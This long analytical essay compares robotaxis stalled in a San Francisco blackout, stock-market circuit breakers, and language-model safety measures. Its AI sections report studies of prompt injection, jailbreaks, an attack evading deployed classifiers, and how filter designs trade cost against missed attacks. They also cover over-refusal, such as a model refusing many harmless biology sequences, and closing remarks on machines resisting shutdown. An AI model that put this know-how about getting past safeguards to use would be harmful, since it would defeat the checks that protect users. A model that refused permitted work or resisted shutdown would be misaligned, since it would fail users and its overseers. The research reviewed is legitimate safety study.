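When requests arrive faster than workers can answer them, the queue in theory keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. Ten workers can answer 20 requests a minute, so if 24 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's decision to suspend service, 220 cars would be waiting, and the next car to send a request would wait 11 minutes. A real fleet has a limited number of cars, so the queue stops growing once so many are stuck that the others send few new requests.

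These figures are illustrative, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long the cars waited. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One worker for every 43 cars can be plenty if cars need help at different times. The blackout caused hundreds of cars to request help on the same evening, which overloaded a check they all shared.

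Waymo has since addressed this in two ways. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In the example, halving the requests to 12 a minute would cut the wait to less than a second once the backlog had cleared. Clearing 220 waiting cars would take nearly half an hour, but if staff had acted after ten minutes, only 40 cars would have been waiting, and clearing them would have taken five minutes. Doubling the number of workers would help just as much, though most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

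Fewer confirmations could also let more mistakes through, if remote workers had been catching them. Nobody outside the industry can tell how often remote workers catch mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles, found that none would disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Human advice can also be wrong. The report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

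### The rescuers were busy too

The people who could move stuck cars were also busier during the blackout. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, reports that emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day and the fire department received 58% more. Dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling more than two and a half hours. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

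City records list three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department. One car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. At about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, firefighters at the substation where the blackout began had to move a car to make room for more crews. The queue therefore cannot explain every blocked road. The records also list seven cases in which stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes.

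The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's, and that most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to the cars. The city does not say in its filing whether the ambulance's delay made anyone's condition worse.

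Waymo described the blackout as a "novel challenge". The city replied that power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen, and that dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor had to call Waymo's chief executive and ask her to get the cars off the road.

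### When stopping is a safe state

When a self-driving car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. An Arizona order issued shortly before the Tempe crash gave a complete stop as an example. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this is too lenient, and he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has failed to reach a safe state. Such a car arguably belongs in the industry's Level 3, where a person must be ready to help, instead of Level 4, where the car can reach a safe state on its own.

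Smith also suspected that companies handle queued requests badly. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. A system that treats each request separately could answer them in the wrong order, adding to the delays caused by the shortage of workers. According to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo later told city supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage.

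Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on where the car is, how long it stays and how many others stop at the same time. Waiting 20 seconds at a dark junction is probably sensible for one taxi, but hundreds of taxis waiting ten minutes each can block the roads that ambulances need, even if they all follow the same cautious rule. Some pauses are meant to stop everyone together, such as a trading halt across a whole financial market, but nobody had planned for the taxis to stop together.

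During a delay, a machine also keeps doing whatever it was already doing. In Tempe, the car was moving at 43 mph, so each second of checking brought it about 19 metres closer to the woman. The cars in San Francisco were already stationary, so a short wait put nobody in immediate danger, and the harm built up over minutes. Uber's car needed to brake first and check afterwards, while Waymo's cars had time to send a request but needed a safe way to stop waiting if no answer came.

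Pulling over is one such way. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. Pulling over frees the lane only if there is space at the kerb, and hundreds of cars looking for a space at once could cause another jam.

### Regulators and the injury record

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that calls for stricter regulation resumed within days of the blackout. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, to have companies test them in exercises with city agencies, and to release data on where and how long cars stop. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety issue for the commission to address in its new rules.

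City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. The company apologised, and both sides agreed that driverless car companies rely too much on first responders to move their vehicles. But Waymo would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

The California Public Utilities Commission has published no finding on the blackout. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that in May its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August they judged the answer responsive and approved an expansion of the service. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for the safety of driverless cars on the road. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September,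 covers permits, airports and vehicle exemptions, and has no section on stopped cars or power cuts.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles went further in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, which announces that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and that local emergency officials can electronically mark off areas for driverless cars to avoid. To meet the 30-second limit, a company needs enough hotline staff for its worst day, when many responders call at once.

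In November 2026 the same department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the US (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

One bad evening is not enough to judge a cautious self-driving car. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo cites data showing its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause serious injury crashes. But a lower crash rate alone would not show how much of the difference comes from asking for confirmation rather than from better sensors or obeying speed limits.

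Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm that caution can cause, such as the death of a patient whose ambulance is delayed. The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarises found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

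## Automatic pauses in financial markets

Unlike Waymo, stock and futures exchanges plan for mass stoppages. When prices move too far or too fast, a rule called a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone at once, for a few seconds, a few minutes or the rest of the day.

American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988. The previous October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' shares, had fallen 22.6% in one day. According to BloombergQuint's *Do 'Circuit Breakers' Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, the official inquiry into the crash recommended a "time-out" to inhibit panic and to show investors where buyers were scarce, so that bargain hunters would come in. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such crashes to bank runs. Investors who expect others to sell have a reason to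 sell first, even if they think the shares are worth more than the current price, and a halt interrupts this rush to sell.

Automated trading programs can respond to one another's trades many times before a person has read the first price. Bart Chilton, then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, therefore called for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*.

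### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Dow was down roughly 9% by about 2:45 pm on 6 May 2010, but it rebounded within minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), a joint investigation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. At 2:32 pm, when investors were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

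High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the investor's program sell faster, although few traders wanted to own the contracts.

At 2:45:28 pm, a safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, and the price rose 3.8% to 1,097 in the next three minutes, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman.

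Such a short pause could work because a price depends on the orders waiting at that moment. Suppose buyers offer to buy only 100 contracts at each price step. An order to sell 2,000 contracts then pushes the price down 20 steps. If buyers return during a pause and offer to buy 1,000 at each step, the same order moves the price only two steps. CME Group (2010) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five seconds. That is plenty of time for a program to react, though barely enough for a person. CME Group credits the pause with the rally that followed.

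The joint report supports part of this account, finding that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. But prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway. A pause triggered only by an extreme fall will often come before a recovery, even if it contributes nothing. Researchers would need to compare many similar crashes, some with a pause and some without, to measure its effect.

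The pause also failed to protect individual shares, which kept trading on the stock exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The market-wide circuit breaker did not help either, because it required a 10% fall, and by 2:32 pm it was too late in the day for a fall of that size to halt trading.

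### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% in three months of 2015. A 5% move in the index, up or down, would halt all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes what happened next. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 pm. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the index had fallen 7%, which closed the market. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 am, 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January. During the four days it was in force, the rule kept the market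 shut for about a third of normal trading hours, and shares lost more than 10% of their value.

On 27 October 1997, US trading stopped for half an hour when the Dow was down 4.5%, then closed for the day when the fall reached about 7%. SEC staff saw little sign that the market had been running out of buyers, and found that the index had fallen as far as the first limit on 11 earlier days since 1945. Many in the industry suspected that the second limit had encouraged people to sell when trading resumed, because it was so close to the first and would close the market for much longer. The next year, the exchanges raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30%.

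### The magnet effect

This suspected effect is called the magnet effect. A fund that wants to sell shares would normally sell them in small lots to avoid pushing the price down. If it expects the market to close early, it may sell everything at once. When many investors do this, the price falls to the limit they were worried about. An AI agent could in principle have a similar incentive if it knew that a halt was near and its training had rewarded finishing tasks.

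Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market mathematically with and without a circuit breaker. With one, prices became much more volatile and trading increased near the price limit that triggers a halt, which made a halt more likely. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains that investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, whatever news arrives, so shares become riskier to own as a halt approaches. Some investors sell, and the price has to drop until others are willing to take the risk.

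A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how much extra volatility matters. If a price moves at random, the chance that it touches a limit at distance d before the end of the day is about

2 × Φ(−d/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of price changes over the rest of the day and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With the market 1% above the limit and σ at 1%, the chance is 32%. If fear of a halt raises σ to 1.5%, the chance rises to 50%.

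The same formula shows why a limit has to suit its market's volatility. In a market with a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, prices would fall 5% at some point on about one day in 22, but with a standard deviation of 1%, they would almost never fall that far. Real markets have more extreme days than this formula predicts. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that volatile markets such as China's need wider limits than the U.S. market does.

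According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the effect of circuit breakers on investors' overall welfare in the model depends on why investors trade. A halt does more harm when they trade to share risks, and it can help when they speculate irrationally.

Evidence from China partly supports the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of share-index futures. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely and traders demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of waiting orders did not grow. They found no significant link between jumps and the distance to the would-be limit in a comparison period without the rule, when the index moved far enough to have caused a halt. But ordinary volatility did not rise near the limit, although the model by Chen and colleagues predicts that it would,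 and the data with the rule cover only four days.

Jian and colleagues also argue that no major economic news explains the falls. This is doubtful for 7 January, when China's central bank had just set a lower exchange rate for the yuan. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the same two days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

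### The American halts of March 2020

After the flash crash, US exchanges lowered their limits to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The new rule first halted trading during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the index reached the 7% limit four times in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges with advice from trading firms, gives the details.

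| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but its decline never reached 13%. The working group concluded that the 7% and 13% limits had not drawn prices toward them, and that the halts had calmed the market, citing steadier prices after trading resumed. But prices are usually most erratic just after the market opens, when three of the halts occurred, so prices would probably have settled somewhat even without a halt.

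Its evidence against a magnet effect is also limited. A fall that continues past 7% after a halt is weak evidence about whether traders had rushed to sell before it. On 16 March the halt came one second after the stock market opened, which left almost no time for a rush. Before the three morning halts, E-mini futures had already reached their overnight limit of 5%. Some traders may have waited for the stock market to open before selling, in which case the overnight limit delayed the fall without preventing it. CME has since widened that limit to 7%.

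Other studies of the same four days disagree about what happened around the halts. In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao (2023) used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. They found that the halts made prices more volatile just after trading resumed and widened the gap between buying and selling prices, but also increased trading and brought in buyers for the hardest-hit shares. They conclude that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

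*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the exchanges' trade body, reports that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders held back from aggressive trading just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. Chen and colleagues, however, found the pattern their model predicts in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a limit, and volatility rose faster the closer the market got. This evidence is not decisive either, because a market near its limit has already fallen a long way, and large falls usually bring volatile trading with or without a circuit breaker.

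The US limits in March 2020 may have frightened investors less than China's did. A 7% fall halted US trading for 15 minutes, but the market would have closed for the day only if it had fallen another 13 percentage points, compared with two in China. The working group draws no conclusion about a magnet effect near 20%, because no US market has come close enough to that limit under the present rules to test it.

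Stopping a whole market also requires exchanges to act together. In March 2020, CME staff learned of each stock-market halt on a conference call and then halted the futures by hand, about a minute after shares had stopped trading. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays. Futures now reopen five minutes before shares, so that traders can use futures prices as a guide when the stock market resumes.

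### Pauses in single shares and futures

Exchanges pause individual shares and futures much more often than whole markets, which gives researchers more cases to study. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues examined pauses in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments traded in the European Union between April and December 2016. Prices were less volatile after a pause, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which made trading more expensive.

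The United States introduced pauses for single shares after the flash crash. They are far more common in a crisis than in quiet times. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28% of shares on the two largest US exchanges had at least one such pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4% in January. Many of the pauses interrupted a recovery in share prices. In the half hour after the market-wide halts, the working group generally found more pauses for shares rising too fast than for shares falling too fast.

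CME still uses pauses of a few seconds in its futures markets. According to Interactive Brokers, a brokerage firm, several occurred in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, as the market reacted to news that the US would suspend new tariffs. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that, after the flash crash, an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

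Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied E-mini trading halts immediately after economic data releases. Prices then deviated systematically from the values that the news justified, mostly by overshooting them. The same kind of pause that may have stopped the E-mini's fall in 2010 can therefore distort its price when news justifies the move.

### False stops and missed crashes

A halt during a justified price move is a false stop, and it blocks everyone who had a good reason to trade. Constant slowness can also do harm. Until 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange collected orders and executed them together in frequent batches. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of its switch to continuous trading, after which the shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices reflected information better. Large companies' shares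 gained little in this respect, so the constant delay had done most harm where trading was already thin.

The American market-wide circuit breaker has a poor record on both false stops and misses. It has halted trading on five days since 1988. SEC staff thought the limits had been too tight in 1997, and Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the limit in March 2020. The circuit breaker did not trigger during the flash crash, when prices did break down. The present 7% limit would probably have halted trading in that crash, but it would just as readily halt trading in a fall caused by bad news. Chen therefore recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely only on the size of a fall.

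## More computation per answer: longer reasoning and added safety filters

A trading halt can help because traders use it to read the news and revise their orders. A language model that waits a minute before answering does nothing in that minute, so its answer is just as likely to be wrong. Developers can slow a model down more usefully by giving it more to compute. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, sometimes using thousands of tokens. Developers can also add safety filters, which are additional models that check the user's request and the answer.

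Extra reasoning does not always improve an answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra reasoning works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. Otherwise, the model may just repeat its mistakes.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning made two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to trick. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by an attacker. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks. In most such tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models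 reasoned for longer.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, so a patient attacker could still expect to succeed at the highest level. They needed about 16 at each of the three middle levels. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

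More reasoning helped little when the rules were unclear. If a request sought information that could be misused, an automated attacker soon found a wording that got an answer, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to their scoring, because many of the reworded questions had legitimate uses and answering them may not have broken any rule. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but someone has to supply the rule first. The permission checkers for coding agents also lacked clear rules until users stated what the agent could touch.

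At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in its input about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. It kept a secret about 60% of the time at the lowest limit and 80% at the highest. But longer reasoning did not make models better at refusing openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

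These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself, which an attacker might be able to read, the result reversed. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Each extra token is another chance to reveal something. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, 100 tokens would reveal something 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens 80% of the time. A password is compromised as soon as it appears, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model repeats it without following it. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because some models use tools while they reason, so a bad step can take effect before the final answer.

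### Why reasoning does little for harmful requests

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, offer an explanation for the lack of improvement on harmful requests. They gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. A simple classifier predicted with 76% to 88% accuracy whether a model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

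They then cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and generated eight answers from that point. The eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, so the remaining four fifths of the reasoning rarely changed that decision.

Compared with no reasoning, reasoning changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. No model improved on both types. Three complied more often with both, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. Reasoning reduced either missed harmful requests or mistaken refusals and increased the other, which a developer could also do by changing a filter's threshold.

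Some requests need no deliberation, so an early decision isn't necessarily bad. The four models are also small. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) predicts that extra computation helps most in models that already resist attacks well. If so, results from small models would be a poor guide to the best models.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which nine reasoning models did worse when they reasoned longer. In one task, the researchers mentioned an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant mathematics and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned longer. With irrelevant computer code in place of the mathematics, it fell to about 80%.

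With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest. The model chose how long to reason, and Gema and colleagues sorted its five answers to each question by length. A confused model may write more, so the length could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. R1's accuracy did not show the same fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit question fell in both setups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

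The effect also depended on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the fruit question, and longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning led several models to rely on plausible but irrelevant details when predicting students' grades, but showing them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

Later work tried to find the point where further reasoning stops helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each step of reasoning about images and made them answer. Many had the right answer early but later changed to a wrong one. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average.

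No developer can use that rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer. It also gives the model credit for lucky guesses. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of ten steps would be right at least once 94% of the time. But luck cannot explain the whole result, because models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Ordinary early stopping saved computation but did not prevent these losses.

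### Reasoning in current models

Stronger models can benefit greatly from more reasoning on hard tasks. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's test results, reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a difficult coding test rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% at every setting. But maximum effort is not always best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high rather than maximum effort.

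The choice of model seems to matter more for security than the amount of reasoning. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which reproduces Anthropic's results for the model Claude Mythos Preview, compares attacks on models that operate a computer. Single attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview with extended reasoning and 0.39% without it. For the older Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.0% with extended reasoning and 14.4% without it. Extended reasoning therefore cut the success rate by about a sixth for Sonnet and did not lower it for Mythos Preview, while attacks succeeded roughly 30 times as often against Sonnet as against Mythos Preview.

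Training probably explains much of the difference in robustness between models. OpenAI reports that in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques for Astra's greater robustness. A model trained this way doesn't need to spend longer on each answer to get the benefit.

### Filters on requests and answers

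A filter can block a harmful answer even when the model would have given it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution, and used a model to generate examples of each to train the filters. One filter checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

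Added safety filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for ordinary service.

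Anthropic then tested a more practical version of the filters with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The filters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. People did better than the automated attacks in a public challenge, where one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

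*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an implementation of these first filters with three newer systems. The first change was to judge each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Testers then found fewer serious weaknesses, but the filters needed 50% more computation. Later changes sharply reduced the computation needed.

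| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a costlier one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Reading of internal activity, then a filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the last system uses less computation than the first is much stronger than the evidence that it protects better. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first system in 695,000 attempts, and one in the last system in 198,000. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between systems.

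The size of the fall in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the table, which compares the systems more directly, the rate falls by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

Anthropic estimates that the newest system adds about 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4. Suppose that answering a million harmless requests costs $10,000. By Anthropic's published figures, the 2025 filters would add $2,370 and about 3,800 refusals, while the newer system would add about $100 and 500 refusals. This comparison slightly favors the newer system, because Opus 4 is larger and more expensive to run than the model the first filters protected, so the same filter adds a smaller percentage to its cost.

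### Why checking in two stages costs less

Most of the saving came from no longer giving every request the most expensive check. A cheap first check examines everything and passes only suspicious cases to a better one. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a fraction f of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

If a first check uses one unit of computation and sends 5% of requests to a second check that uses ten, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units per request, 85% less than running the second check on every request. This arrangement also refuses few harmless requests, because the first check only flags requests and the second decides whether to refuse them. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second refuses 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests.

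The disadvantage is that the second check never runs on harmful requests the first one misses. Suppose the first check, which uses less computation, flags 95% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those it receives. Together they catch 85.5%, compared with 90% if every request went to the second check. Making the first check more sensitive recovers most of the loss. If it flags 99% of harmful requests but sends on 10% of all traffic, the pair catches 89.1% and uses an average of two units of computation per request. Correlated errors do less damage in this arrangement than when either check can block alone, because if both checks tend to miss the same requests, the second would have missed them anyway.

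The formula also explains Anthropic's last large reduction in computation. In its first two-stage system, the first filter used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on 10% of traffic. The average computation was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a second-stage check, and the first filter accounted for more than three quarters of it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced that filter with a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity that the model already produces while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate filter.

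The first stage uses almost no computation and 5.5% of traffic goes to the second, so the average computation falls to about 0.055 of a second-stage check. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, the same reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Newer models and better engineering had already cut the second-stage filter's computation to about a third.

The probe also makes different mistakes from a filter. Its judgements were less correlated with those of a separate filter than the judgements of two such filters were with each other. Combining a probe with a filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters, and used less computation. Voting among similar models, by contrast, had achieved less than half of the possible gain.

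Filters can also reason before they decide, as Claude Code's classifier does when its quick first decision is to block. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reads a policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI warns that the model can take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The larger version of the model was no more accurate than the smaller one on either of two standard tests of content moderation.

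### What filters miss and whom they obstruct

When Anthropic announced its newest filters in January 2026, no tester had found a universal jailbreak for them. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) reported that one attack could evade deployed classifiers almost completely, with hardly any loss in answer quality. Earlier attacks often made a model less capable, which limited the help an attacker could get. Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance across 28 attacks, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

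Added safeguards still prevent many attacks, but they protect less against an attacker who can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them, so the safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once 65% of the time, even with the safeguards.

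The average refusal rate can also be low when a few users are refused often. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well models screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences but also 37.6% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.8 separated them much better, refusing 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. If one request in 1,000 came from such work, a 37.6% refusal rate on those requests would add less than 0.04 percentage points to the overall average, even though a biologist might find the model almost unusable.

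When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reduced the effect of safety filters mistakenly blocking harmless requests. If a filter flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no such switch, and adds that the filters appear quite sensitive.

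When a safety filter diverts a task to another model, the answer may be worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks and Fable 5 passed 22.0%. Fable 5's pass rate was only 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may have been harder, so the filters may not have caused the whole difference.

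## Uncertain goals and unclear instructions

Longer reasoning and safety filters help a model apply written rules, but a user's request often leaves out the rule that matters, such as whose files an agent may delete. These omissions cause failures when the system guesses. A system that remains unsure what its user wants, which is called goal uncertainty, can avoid some of these failures if it notices what is missing and the user answers its question well.

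### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple mathematical game to work out whether the machine's doubt about its goal removes this reason.

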